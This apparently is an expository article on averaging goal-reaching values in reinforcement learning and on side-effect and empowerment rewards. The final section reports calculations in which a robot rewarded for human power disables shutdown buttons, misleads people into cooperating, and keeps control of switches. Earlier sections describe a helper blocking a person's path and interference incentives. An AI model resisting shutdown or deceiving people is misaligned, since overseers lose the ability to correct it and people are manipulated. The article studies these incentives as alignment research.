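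The split also suggests a faster way to compute A. We can train a second network, which receives only the state, to predict V(s,g) for goals drawn uniformly at random. If we train it to minimize squared error, it learns the mean over goals, which is A(s). One evaluation of this network then replaces the average over 400 goals. A state-only component within the original network need not equal A, because we could add any function of the state to this component and subtract it from the rest without changing V(s,g).

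### Outputs that need converting first

Many of these networks do not output V(s,g). If a network outputs distances, we have to convert each distance d to γ^d before averaging. Suppose the network outputs 100 steps for every unreachable goal. The average distance from the hub is then (0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 100)/6 = 33.8 steps, which converts to a value of 0.03. Converting each distance before averaging gives the correct value, 0.617. Averaging first can also reverse the ranking of two states. If one state has goals at distances 1 and 99 and another has two goals at distance 40, the second has the lower average distance, but at γ = 0.9 the first has an average value of 0.45 and the second only 0.015.

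Averages of log-values are averages of distances with a different sign and scale, so they have the same problem. The formula for converting a distance d to a value also depends on the units of d. ReQRL counts distance in blocks of k steps, so its values are γ^(kd). For TMD, the distance is −log H(s,g) in the ideal case, and the value is e^(−d).

Contrastive scores are more difficult. Let ρ(s,g) be the visit share of g from s under the policy in the data, divided by the frequency of g in the data. For simplicity, we leave out the action. The best possible score depends on which examples the training compares:

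| Comparison in training | Best score | Undetermined term |
|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time, real or random | log ρ(s,g) | None |
| One state with many goals | log ρ(s,g) + c(s) | Depends on the state |
| One goal with many states | log ρ(s,g) + c(g) | Depends on the goal |
| Both directions | log ρ(s,g) + c | Constant |

Eysenbach and colleagues' main method uses single state-goal pairs. *ViSA* (2026) gives the result for comparing one state with many goals. This training only compares a state's scores with each other, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't affect training. But it directly changes the state's average over goals, which is what we want to measure. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) uses comparisons in both directions, which leave only a constant undetermined.

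*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) points out that one can estimate the undetermined term from many random pairs, because ρ(s,g) averaged over goals drawn from the data is always 1. For the same reason, the average of the corrected ρ carries no information about s. Converting ρ back to visit shares doesn't help either, since a single policy's visit shares add up to 1 from any state. If the agent in the data chose at random among the rooms, the shares from the hub would be 0.1 for the hub and 0.3 for each room, so the average over all six states would be 1/6, the same as from the cell.

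Subtracting the score that g has when the agent starts in g leaves the logarithm of the policy's expected γ^T, as in the earlier paper by Myers and colleagues on temporal distances. This removes the goal's frequency and any undetermined term that depends only on the goal, but not a term that depends on the state. For the fork, suppose the data policy also goes left half the time. Summing the expected values of γ^T then gives 2.3 for the start, 1.9 for the hub and 1 for the cell, compared with exact counts of 5.23, 3.7 and 1.

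These totals improve if we include the action again and take the best first action for each goal. The hub's total rises to the correct 3.7, because one action is enough to choose a room. The start's total rises only to 3.61, because after going right the agent still chooses a room at random. The start therefore ranks below the hub, although it ranks above the hub in the exact count. TMD's extra conditions are meant to remove this error by making every later choice optimal too.

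### Reaching a state in continuous spaces

In a continuous space, the probability of arriving at one exact point is usually zero, so "reaching a state" needs another definition. A simple one is to count the agent as having arrived when it comes within some radius of the goal. Values then stay between 0 and 1, and the estimator works as before. But a larger radius raises the values, and if distance is measured in a straight line, an agent may count as having reached a goal on the other side of a thin wall.

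For Eysenbach and colleagues, the value is the probability density of the goal among the agent's discounted future states. Probability density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. It can be greater than 1, so the limit of 0.5/√m on the standard error no longer applies. It also depends on the units. Measuring positions on a floor in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 10,000, but leaves the ratios between densities unchanged.

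Ji and colleagues note that the usual definitions of central states in a network make sense only for discrete states and actions, and call temporal distance a natural generalization. Averaging e^(−d) over goals, where d is Myers and colleagues' distance, gives a continuous counterpart of A. A continuous space has no number of states to multiply by, so C has no direct equivalent. We also have to choose a distribution of goals, because what counts as equal weighting depends on the coordinates. ReQRL measures distances only in coordinates that its users select as relevant to the goals. If these are positions on the floor, a robot that has fallen over gets the same average as one standing in the same place.

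## Experiments that reward agents for the average

Krakovna and colleagues added averaged goal-reaching value to agents' rewards to stop them from doing needless damage. A designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room rarely lists everything it should leave intact. The method assumes that the agent may later get another task in the same environment, without a reset in between. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer do any later task that needs the vase.

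### A reward for future tasks

At every step, the agent receives the reward for its current task plus

β × D(s) × A(s),

where D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. D(s) is the probability that the current task ends now and an unknown one begins. The factor β sets how much future tasks matter, and the experimenters chose the largest β that still let the agent do its current task.

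Breaking a vase lowers A because the agent can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact. Suppose a room has 20 places to stand and ten vases. There are 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 states, and with γ close to 1, A starts close to 1. Each broken vase halves A, so the first lowers it by about 0.5, while the tenth lowers it only from about 0.002 to 0.001. The total penalty grows with the damage, but an agent whose task forces it to break nine vases has little reason to spare the tenth.

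Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in small gridworlds, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put:

- Vase: a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and a longer path goes around it.
- Box: a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one pushes it to where the agent can still move it.
- Soko-coin: the agent has to collect two or three coins, with as many boxes in the way. It can save time by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.
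- Sushi: a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person, who eats it. The agent can reach its own goal without touching the dish.

The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. These are side effects in every environment except Sushi, where the unwanted act is taking the dish off the belt. "Exact" agents stored a separate value for each state and goal, and "network" agents used a universal value function approximator.

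| Added reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Future tasks, network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.05 |

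In the second row, the start is the only goal, so the reward treats all irreversible acts alike. It protects the vase, which the agent can avoid, but it doesn't distinguish between the two ways of pushing the box, because both are irreversible. Collecting a coin is also irreversible.

With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the network agent caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the added reward. The network agent learned from goals drawn from a store of 100 states it had encountered, so the estimation errors described in the previous section may explain some of the remaining side effects. The experiments show that the average can separate careful from careless behaviour when the agent computes it accurately, but all the environments were small and deterministic. They also had only a few kinds of damage, so it is unclear how well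 equal weights work when most states are irrelevant to anyone's future tasks.

### Why the agent takes the sushi

Once the person eats the dish, no state with the dish intact can be reached, so an agent rewarded for A moves the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. To define it, they set the reward for the current task to zero and choose a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The agent has an interference incentive if some other policy earns more of the added reward than the baseline does.

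Their smallest example has two states. The baseline policy moves the agent from x₀ to x₁, where it stays forever, but the agent can also choose to stay in x₀. At γ = 0.9, C is 1.9 in x₀ and 1 in x₁. With β = 1 and both goals equally likely, the added reward per step is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 in x₀ and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in x₁. Staying in x₀ forever earns 0.095/0.1 = 0.95 in total, and following the baseline earns 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545, so the agent stays in x₀ and blocks a change that would have happened by default.

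Weighting the goals differently could remove the agent's incentive to interfere, but the weights would have to be very uneven. If goals x₀ and x₁ have probabilities F₀ and F₁, the agent interferes whenever F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁. At γ = 0.9, x₁ would have to be at least ten times as likely as x₀ to prevent this.

### Crediting only what would have been possible anyway

The solution is to compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode. Both then pursue the same future goal, and the one that arrives first waits for the other. The reward comes only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, if the agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the goal is worth

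γ^max(n, n′) = min(γ^n, γ^n′).

The agent therefore gets no extra credit for reaching a goal faster than the reference agent could, and no credit for a goal the reference agent can't reach. In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x₁ after one step. If the agent has stayed in x₀, it gets 0 for the goal x₀ and 0.9 for the goal x₁. If it has moved to x₁, it gets 0 and 1, so following the baseline is now better.

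This reward creates the same incentives as the earlier relative reachability penalty, which charges the agent for each goal that is harder to reach than it would have been by default. For a single goal, the penalty is

max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n) = γ^n′ − min(γ^n, γ^n′).

The agent can't affect γ^n′, so minimizing the penalty is the same as maximizing the minimum.

The comparison must be goal by goal, because if we penalized only a fall in C below its value for the reference agent, an agent could destroy one option and make up for it with another. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection to penalizing a loss of empowerment. An agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might leave empowerment unchanged, and so receive no penalty for breaking the vase. The corrected reward therefore requires the full table of goal-reaching values, not just the average A.

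The correction also makes the reward measure how many of the options available by default the agent has preserved, so it never rewards the agent for gaining options. Suppose that in the fork, doing nothing takes the agent into the cell. After one step, the reference agent is in L and can reach no other state. An agent that has gone right to the hub can't reach L, so its corrected total is 0, while an agent in the cell gets 1. Without the correction, the agent at the hub gets 3.7 and the agent in the cell still gets 1.

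In the Sushi environment, the correction reduced interference from 1 to 0 for exact agents and from 0.64 to 0.05 for network agents. The side-effect figures did not change.

### Chance and the choice of baseline

The corrected reward removes the interference incentive because no policy can earn more of the added reward than following the baseline does. For every goal, max(n, n′) is at least n′, so γ^max(n, n′) is at most γ^n′, which is what the agent gets by following the baseline. The proof assumes a deterministic world, in which an agent that follows the baseline is always in the same state as the reference agent.

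If outcomes are random, the agent and the reference agent can end up in different states even if both do nothing. Suppose the wind will push a cart irreversibly to the left or the right with equal probability, unless the agent holds it. If the wind is simulated separately for each agent, an agent that does nothing matches the reference agent half the time, so its corrected total averages 0.5. An agent that holds the cart can still push it in one step to whichever side the reference agent's cart is on. This gives 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

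Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the two agents under the same random events. In their example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. With this comparison, the cart example correctly gives 1 for doing nothing and 0.9 for holding the cart. But they say it is unclear how to make this comparison outside a simulator, where nobody can rerun the same events with a different action.

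The proof also takes the baseline policy as given, but where the baseline starts affects the agent's incentives. The original relative reachability method restarted it from the agent's previous state at every step. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will blow over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so a restarted baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The agent would have a reason to close it if the baseline ran from the start of the episode, when the door was still closed.

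However, starting from the beginning can make an agent undo its own work. If its task is to take a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken by default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing this by giving the task reward for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of for taking it off the belt.

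### Random rewards instead of single states

Attainable utility preservation is a related method that replaces the goal states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

λ × average over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|,

where Q_i(s, a) is the best value the agent can achieve for auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The absolute value means that the agent also pays for increasing its ability to earn these rewards, whereas the corrected future-task reward ignores such gains.

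They objected that reachability is hard to scale because the number of state pairs grows with the square of the number of states. Their test environment, SafeLife, has billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and its side effects are changes to green cells, which the task reward ignores.

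In this experiment, the penalty used a single auxiliary reward function. It came from a network that had learned to compress images of the grid into one number. The table compares the trained agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
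| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These agents were tested in the environments they had trained in. In a separate test on the easiest task, the penalty still reduced side effects when every episode used a new environment. If λ was too large, the agent stopped moving.

Surprisingly, one almost arbitrary reward function was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that the optimal values of different reward functions are strongly correlated across states, so an act that destroys value for many of them usually destroys value for any particular one. In a two-way table like the one in the previous section, state effects would then account for most of the variance, and a single goal could stand in for the average. In the fork, however, state effects account for only 39% of the variance. The suspected correlation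 also doesn't explain the results with four and eight auxiliary rewards, which surprised the experimenters because adding more had reduced side effects in earlier, smaller gridworlds.

### Walking off with the key

An agent can preserve all of its own options and still take away someone else's. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) therefore rewards an agent for the values of other agents. In the most general version, the agent's extra reward when it finishes its task is the expected value of its final state for whoever acts next, weighted by a "caring coefficient".

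In another version, two agents act at the same time, and the first receives a share of the second's reward. Both have to build a box in a factory that has only one key, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The second agent follows a fixed policy.

| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
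| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With a very low coefficient, the first agent leaves with the key. If it returned the key, it would lose 1 and the second agent would gain 90, so it returns the key once the coefficient exceeds 1/90. Above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, and so loses 8 while the second gains 8. This extra consideration leaves the total unchanged and only shifts the loss from the second agent to the first.

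Rewarding the first agent for its own A would give it no reason to return the key, because carrying the key does not reduce what it can reach. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on whose values enter the average. But the experiment provides little evidence about averaging over unknown goals, because the experimenters specified the second agent's reward themselves. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution of other agents' values. They also warn that an agent might avoid finishing its task if finishing triggers a penalty for the harm it has done.

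### Giving another agent more choice

One way to help someone whose goals are unknown is to increase the number of states they can reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers this way and estimated the other agent's choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the other agent can reach in a fixed number of steps.
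- Entropic choice is the entropy of the state it will be in after that many steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action.

Discrete choice is the closest to C, but uses a sharp cut-off instead of discounting. The two entropies are easier to estimate from observed behaviour, but they depend on what the other agent tends to do, not just on what it could do. At the fork's hub, a person who always enters room a has an entropic and an immediate choice of zero, but their empowerment is still 1.58 bits because they could also enter b or c.

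The test environments included small grids with a door or a dead end, and foraging, resource and tag environments. The helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. This is encouraging evidence for rewarding reachable states when another agent's success depends on having more of them.

The dead-end grid also produced a failure in which the helper blocked the other agent's path. The fork shows why a helper might do this. Suppose a person at the start is about to go left into the cell, and a helper receives the person's C as a reward at every step. If the helper does nothing, it earns 5.23 now and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 5.23 + 9 = 14.23. If it blocks the way to the cell, the person's C at the start falls to 4.33, but the person then has to go through the hub to one of the rooms, and the helper's discounted total is 4.33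 + 0.9 × 3.7 + 8.1 = 15.76. Because this total is higher, the helper blocks the way even if the person wants to be in the cell.

### A robot that unlocks a door

Heitzig and Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, reward a robot for human power, using the sum over goals that their 2026 axioms later supported. Let X be the sum of a person's squared attainment chances. With one person, the robot's reward in their experiment is

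−1/X^1.1.

This rises from −1 to −0.47 as X goes from 1 to 2, but only from −0.079 to −0.037 as X goes from 10 to 20. With several people, the robot adds up everyone's 1/X before applying the exponent, so it gains most by helping those with the fewest options.

The test used a single small gridworld, in which a locked door stands between a person and a green square. Only the robot can fetch the key and open the door. It does not know that the person wants to reach the green square, and treats every open cell as a possible goal. In training, the robot first learns how a simulated person would pursue each goal, then learns which of its own actions increase the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

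The last step is a good sign, because a robot that unlocked the door and stayed in the doorway would have left the person as stuck as before. But a plain count of reachable cells would reward the same sequence, so the experiment doesn't test the features that distinguish this measure from C. Training also used exploration bonuses, so it's hard to tell how easily a robot would find the sequence from the power reward alone. The experiment had only one simulated person and a grid small enough to store every value in a table.

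Heitzig and Potham worked out by hand what the robot would do in several other situations. In one, a person orders one of two actions but makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the robot acts at once, the person gets the right result with probability 0.9. If it asks for confirmation twice and starts again whenever the answers differ, the person's attainment chance rises to 0.988 at γ = 0.99. Asking a third time would lower it slightly because of the delay, so the robot asks twice and then obeys.

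Another calculation covers whether the robot would let a person pause or destroy it. Suppose the person has a baseline X of 100 with the robot's help, and at each step has a 1% chance of pressing each available button. The robot disables both buttons only if the person's X without its help would be about 1 or less. If X without help is between about 1 and 100, it enables only the pause button. If the chance of destruction falls to 0.1% per step, the robot enables both buttons once X without help is above about 92. A robot that considers itself very useful can therefore have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though its reward counts only their power.

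The robot may also mislead people. In a two-person example, each person can cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, their chances of success are 1 and 1/3, and neither gains by switching. If both cooperate, each has a chance of 3/4. The robot can get both to cooperate by making each believe that the other will defect, because cooperating is the best response to defection. This raises its reward from −10^1.1 to −3.56^1.1, or from about −12.6 to −4.0. The plain sum of the chances also rises, from 1.33 to 1.5, so the incentive to mislead does not depend on squaring the chances.

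In a last example, the robot opens a series of boxes containing switches that each control some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot gives the person the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because handing those over too would only delay the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person does, and its reward doesn't penalize this.
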